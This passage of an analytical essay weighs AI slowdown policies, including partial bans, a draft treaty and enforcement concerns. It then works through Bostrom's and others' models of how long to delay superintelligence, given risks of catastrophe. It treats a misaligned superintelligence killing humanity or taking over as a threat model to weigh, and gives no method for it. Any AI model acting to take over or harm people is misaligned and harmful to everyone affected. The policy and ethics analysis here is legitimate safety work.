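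### Whether partial measures lead to a treaty

On Anarchia, raising a dike that is already higher than the lowest one protects nobody. By that reasoning, a state law against data centres is useless. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested condensing the essay into the slogan that anything that doesn't move the world towards international coordination is counterproductive.

But the families on Anarchia can also see one another's dikes. None wants to pay for a high dike unless the others will build one too, so one family has to go first. The reader who hoped that a few like-minded states could press the others into an agreement also favoured local laws, as long as they did not hinder a global one.

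The draft treaty comes with a possible route to it that starts with partial measures. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, and after that they would agree on limits. Scher and colleagues say arms control has usually developed this way.

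Starting with a partial ban and closing the gaps later can be very slow. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests. Countries finished negotiating a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

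Partial measures can also make people think the problem is already solved, and few people campaign for a law they think already exists. Kuperman (2026) notes in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that many Americans believed the country had already banned asbestos. But Congress did not give the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it until 2016, and the agency did not ban chrysotile, one cancer-causing type, until 2024.

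Kuperman writes about advocates' efforts to persuade sitting politicians. He thinks politicians ignore even popular causes unless their seats are at risk. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, for example, but it remains illegal under federal law. He would rather elect different politicians, and he wants Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to become president.

A commenter objected, using invented numbers, that a plan with a 10% chance of persuading the next president, whoever it is, to accept a treaty is clearly better than one with a 1% chance of making Yudkowsky president. Kuperman replied that people can pursue both, and that enough politicians will care only once it is clear that voters do. He is probably right that the plans help each other, but a small movement still has to decide where to send its money and volunteers.

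Politicians seem to be starting to listen. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs the think tank CeSIA, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. If that continued, a majority of the 535 members would have done so in about 15 months. But talking about a danger is much easier than voting to restrict an industry, and the author counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests.

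The same author describes a letter that around ten organizations sent to an international consultation. The organizations privately took catastrophic risks seriously, but their letter named no specific risk because they worried that officials who disagreed would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it. A campaign against data centres could have the same problem. If it wins supporters by talking only about electricity bills, they may lose interest once their bills fall, and they will have little reason to support a treaty against superintelligence.

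These political effects could easily matter more than the delay. On the figures used for the ten-year slowdown, a campaign that won a 12-day delay would do no good overall if it also lowered the chance of an international agreement by 0.2 percentage points.

Yudkowsky is more flexible than his phrase about a ban being effective everywhere suggests. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, he and Soares recommend kill switches for AI chips as a cheap step that might help in marginal cases but would not solve the problem. He also seems to have helped improve the American data-centre moratorium, although it would bind only the United States.

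### Whether a ban needs tyranny

Some critics say that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a ban. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that some people wrongly said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities without giving ordinary people daily orders. He thinks a law against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre would hardly affect most people. He and Soares add that people could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars.

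This is a good answer as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, but not if a home computer is enough. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be wrong. They propose the research ban partly so that governments never need to monitor them.

But the research ban would itself intrude on people's lives. Governments could interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organizations and punish anyone who published or taught prohibited ideas. Scher and colleagues think this would be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They also cite as a precedent US law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. The courts have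 never settled whether this violates the right to free speech.

How dangerous these powers would be depends on who holds them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who lives in Russia explained that Russian laws are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Such officials could use a ban on research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence in the same way. The draft would treat any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

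Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, but they think the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This should worry people who expect AI companies to succeed in controlling superintelligence, even though they are otherwise the least likely to support a ban.

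Governments could reduce the potential for abuse by restricting only a few kinds of research. But algorithms would then improve faster, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually the computers in people's homes.

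## What a delay is worth if the catastrophe still comes

Any of these measures might delay superintelligence without making it safer. The value of the extra time would then depend partly on what one counts and on what superintelligence would do if it didn't kill everyone. If it would cure cancer, for example, some people would die of cancer during the delay.

### If everyone dies anyway

If catastrophe is certain and a 5% cut postpones it by 12 days, the 8.2 billion people alive would gain about 270 million life-years in total. Preventing 6.7 million ordinary deaths would add about as many if each person saved lived another 40 years.

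The catastrophe would also kill slightly more people. In 12 days about 4.3 million babies are born and 2 million people die, so about 2.3 million more people would be alive when it happened. The probability of extinction would be 100% with or without the delay.

The delay is therefore good if one counts life-years, slightly bad if one counts the people superintelligence kills, and pointless if one cares only about whether humanity survives.

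The number of people killed is a poor way to judge a delay that ends in the same catastrophe, because every birth during the delay adds a victim. By that standard, a plague that killed half the world the day before the catastrophe would be an improvement, since the catastrophe would then kill fewer people.

A delay has value even if it only postpones death. A surgeon who saves a patient's life also only postpones death, perhaps by thirty years. Twelve days is far less, but many people with a terminal illness would endure a lot to get them. A ten-year slowdown that ended in catastrophe would still give the world around 80 billion life-years, and an eight-year-old would live to eighteen.

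If we count life-years, a delay that saves nobody can even be worth more than a measure that might save everyone. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.066 percentage points, the generous estimate for a 12-day delay, reduces expected deaths by 5.4 million. At 40 more years of life per person, that adds 216 million life-years, while postponing an inevitable catastrophe by 12 days adds 270 million. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would still choose the lower probability, and so would someone counting life-years if the survivors could expect to live for centuries.

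### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence went well, it might make such long lives possible by greatly speeding up medical research and perhaps ending most disease and ageing. With a delay, more people would then die before the cures arrived.

A simple calculation gives the point at which a year's delay saves as many people as it costs. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone if it arrives now, and d the share of people who die each year. Assume that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone would prevent all those deaths. If it arrives now, the average share of people who survive is 1 − p. If it arrives in a year, when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to p′, the share is (1 − d)(1 − p′). The two are equal when:

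p − p′ = (1 − p) × d/(1 − d) ≈ d × (1 − p)

According to the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so d is about 0.75%. A year's delay therefore has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75% × (1 − p) to prevent more deaths than it causes.

| Probability of catastrophe now | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Fall as a share of the risk |
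|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.15 points | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 0.004 points | 0.004% |

The higher the risk of catastrophe, the less a delay has to achieve to be worthwhile, because the people who die while waiting would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a risk of 80%, they would have had only a 20% chance of living to benefit from superintelligence.

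This means that pessimists' estimates pass the test easily. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.5%, on the bell curve used earlier, expects a year's delay to lower it by about 0.14 points, which is more than thirty times what the test requires. The more pessimistic version of that curve, where a year lowers the probability by only 0.01 points, also passes, because such a high risk leaves little chance that anyone will live to see the cures. Greenblatt's estimates for a ten-year slowdown, which average at least 2.6 points a year, pass at any level of risk.

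People who think superintelligence is fairly safe have more reason to object to a delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a year of delay has to remove about a seventh of that risk to be worthwhile. That is a lot to expect from a law that slows AI research without helping safety research.

The calculation counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If superintelligence could make them young again, an 80-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as much as a 20-year-old who did. If it could only cure particular diseases, many of the people who died during a delay would have lost only a few years of life, and the delay would do much less harm.

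### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long people now alive should want to wait. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having dangerous heart surgery than playing Russian roulette. The surgery may kill the patient, but the disease will kill him if he refuses. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

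His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world is younger than its early thirties. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk that low for good, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now therefore gives more expected years of life if:

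(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever p is below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit falls to 33%. If it would also make each year of life twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

The high limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting and assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

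People should then wait until another year would cost more lives than it saved. Bostrom's formula is equivalent to launching when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the risk each year. These values give a launch risk of 18.6%.

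A starting risk of 5% is already below 18.6%, so people should launch superintelligence at once. A risk of 20% takes eight months to fall to that level, 50% takes 9.4 years, and 80% takes 13.8 years. Someone who would have 40 more years of life without superintelligence could, at a starting risk of 80%, expect about 280 from an immediate launch and about 820 from waiting 13.8 years.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 80%, people should wait 1.9 years if research removes 90% of the risk each year, because the job is soon nearly finished. If research makes no progress at all, they should launch immediately, because waiting gains them nothing. (At 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%. His formula gives 31.4 years for the second, so that entry looks like a slip.)

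### Why the best delay may be longer

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 per year, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. This rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, when the true number is about 62 million. Real death rates are low for most people now alive and rise steeply as they age.

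If the starting risk is 20%, replacing the model's annual death rate of 1/40 with the actual 0.75% lengthens the best delay from eight months to more than eleven years. Eleven years is an overestimate, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But even at 1.5% a year, twice the present rate, the best delay would be about five years, so the eight-month figure greatly understates the delay the model supports.

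His later models change the assumptions about what people value. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
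| Later years count for 3% less each year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life is twice as good after superintelligence | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

The second row includes discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that come later. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. People then stand to gain less than twice what they risk, instead of 35 times as much. Discounting matters most when safety research is slow. If the research removes 1% of the risk each year, discounting lengthens the best delay at a starting risk of 80% from 14 years to 76.

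Better lives after superintelligence are a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. If the risk of catastrophe is above about 34% and research is removing 10% of that risk each year, people should still wait, however good the future might be, because a short wait noticeably improves their chance of reaching it.

The last row allows for diminishing returns to long life. Ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would have 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, although the average number of years would be the same. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies of how people value their own health and survival, and including it lengthens the delays only modestly.

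He also considers when a pause would help most. In one example, superintelligence is five years away, and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Researchers can then study the system directly, and they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the year after that. Progress then slows again. If the risk starts at 50%, people should pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If they could also choose how quickly to build it, they would skip all five slow years.

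Bostrom advises the world to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this reason, which also counts against a 5% cut today. But the advice depends heavily on the invented rates. If the starting risk in the same example were 80%, people would keep all five slow years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

If ordinary medicine improved, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer one would be justified. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year once the system was built but before its release, the 2.2-year pause would grow to 7.4 years. If people also discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%, it would grow to 22 years. If near-superintelligent AI instead doubled the death rate, perhaps by making biological weapons easier to build, the pause would shrink to 1.3 years.

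One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because his argument for hurrying relies on people having no other way to avoid dying of old age. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far.

The best length of delay also differs from person to person. If the risk of catastrophe is 80%, a healthy 20-year-old gains from a year's delay that lowers the risk by more than about 0.014 percentage points. A man of about 85, who has roughly a 10% chance of dying within the year, needs the delay to lower it by 2 percentage points. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, as some theories of justice do, would justify launching sooner. He also worries that a pause could go on indefinitely, because the people in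 charge would usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

His results show that someone who cares only about people now alive, and thinks the risk is high, can still want a delay of ten years or more. He does not recommend a policy, though. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and an attempt to delay it could fail or backfire.

### Who would accept the gamble

Bostrom's calculation assumes that people want as many good years of life as possible. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want other things, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and the survival of that world. Unlike a surgeon, who asks the patient before operating, a planner adding up life-years would decide for everyone, and many people would refuse if asked.

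Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might want an earlier one for hers. But this answers only part of Kulveit's objection, because a grandmother who would risk her own life for another thousand years may still refuse to risk her grandchildren's lives, however good the odds look on average.

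The simplest model also gives the same result if, as Bostrom notes, p stands for the share of people who die at launch instead of the probability that everyone does. If 97% of people died at once and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. Hardly anyone would choose that outcome for everyone, so average lifespan can't be the only thing that matters. One can reject it and still accept some risks to everyone, because a shared risk gives each person the same chance of a long life, while here most people have no chance.

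Other readers pointed out that superintelligence might lead to outcomes worse than death. A few powerful people might use an obedient system to rule everyone else forever, and technology that could cure any disease could also prolong torture. Bostrom's models leave out such outcomes. If these outcomes are reasonably likely, some of the long lives he counts as benefits would be harms, and people should want to wait longer.

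Taking the same gamble repeatedly is also dangerous. If people accept a 1% chance of extinction every year to avoid delaying AI, the chance that humanity dies out within a century is 63%. Even at 0.75% a year, it is 53%.

Bostrom could reply that people need to launch superintelligence successfully only once. Afterwards, with a death rate of 0.07%, a year's delay to any further technology would lead to only a tenth as many deaths, so the same reasoning would justify only much smaller risks. That is a good answer if a single launch determines the outcome, but it is weaker if companies release a series of ever more powerful systems, each with its own chance of disaster, and the cures for ageing arrive only with the last.

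### People who are not yet born

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. If nobody is ever born again, the only loss he counts is those people's deaths. He also leaves out children born during the delay, although the launch would determine whether they lived for a few years or for centuries.

He told LessWrong readers that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies.

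One critic thought this made the conclusion almost automatic. If humanity should gamble any amount on long lives for the present generation, and only AI can provide them, then it should obviously gamble on AI. The critic also said that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the comfort of present citizens, often by leaving debts to later ones. He is probably right about the spending, but people can care much more about themselves than about their descendants and still think it would be terrible to have none.

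Bostrom himself took the opposite side in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if future lives count as much as present ones, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Suppose that civilization could last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, and lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would make up for the loss. If a 12-day delay lowered the probability by only 0.0003 percentage points, as in the pessimistic case, the expected gain would still be about 100,000 times the loss.

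The two papers are compatible because their calculations include different people. If the risk is 5%, a one-year delay that lowered it by half a percentage point would do slightly more harm than good for people now alive, but would be an enormous net benefit for everyone who might live later.

Waiting can be dangerous for future generations too. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against the risk from other threats to humanity, which accumulates every year. The break-even is the same as before, except that d is now the yearly chance that humanity is destroyed by something superintelligence could have prevented. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from superintelligence is 80%, a year's delay has to lower the risk from superintelligence by 0.02 percentage points to break even. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent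 could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also warned that selfish people would accept a higher risk, so giving them safer methods might encourage them to launch sooner instead of reducing the risk.

Another argument, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that counting future lives does not support a delay. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would leave a civilization of AIs, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave none. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, so they should count the AIs' lives too if the AIs were conscious and lived well. On this view, the standard case for delay depends on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species. Without that preference, the main harm of a takeover would be the deaths of people now alive, and Bostrom's 2026 calculation would be the relevant one.

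The argument is right that the standard case is missing a step. Human extinction is not the same as the end of everything valuable, and anyone who equates them has to explain why AIs would have worse lives or none worth counting. But a delay could still be justified, because most people aren't utilitarians and can reasonably want humans to have descendants for its own sake.

Utilitarians can also reply that nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not care about anyone's well-being, including that of other AIs. The argument's defenders answer that an AI civilization could just as easily be better than ours. But the case for delay disappears only if an AI civilization would be about as good as ours on average. If it were half as good, a takeover would still destroy half the value of a billion-year future, and lowering the probability of a takeover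 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of five million years.
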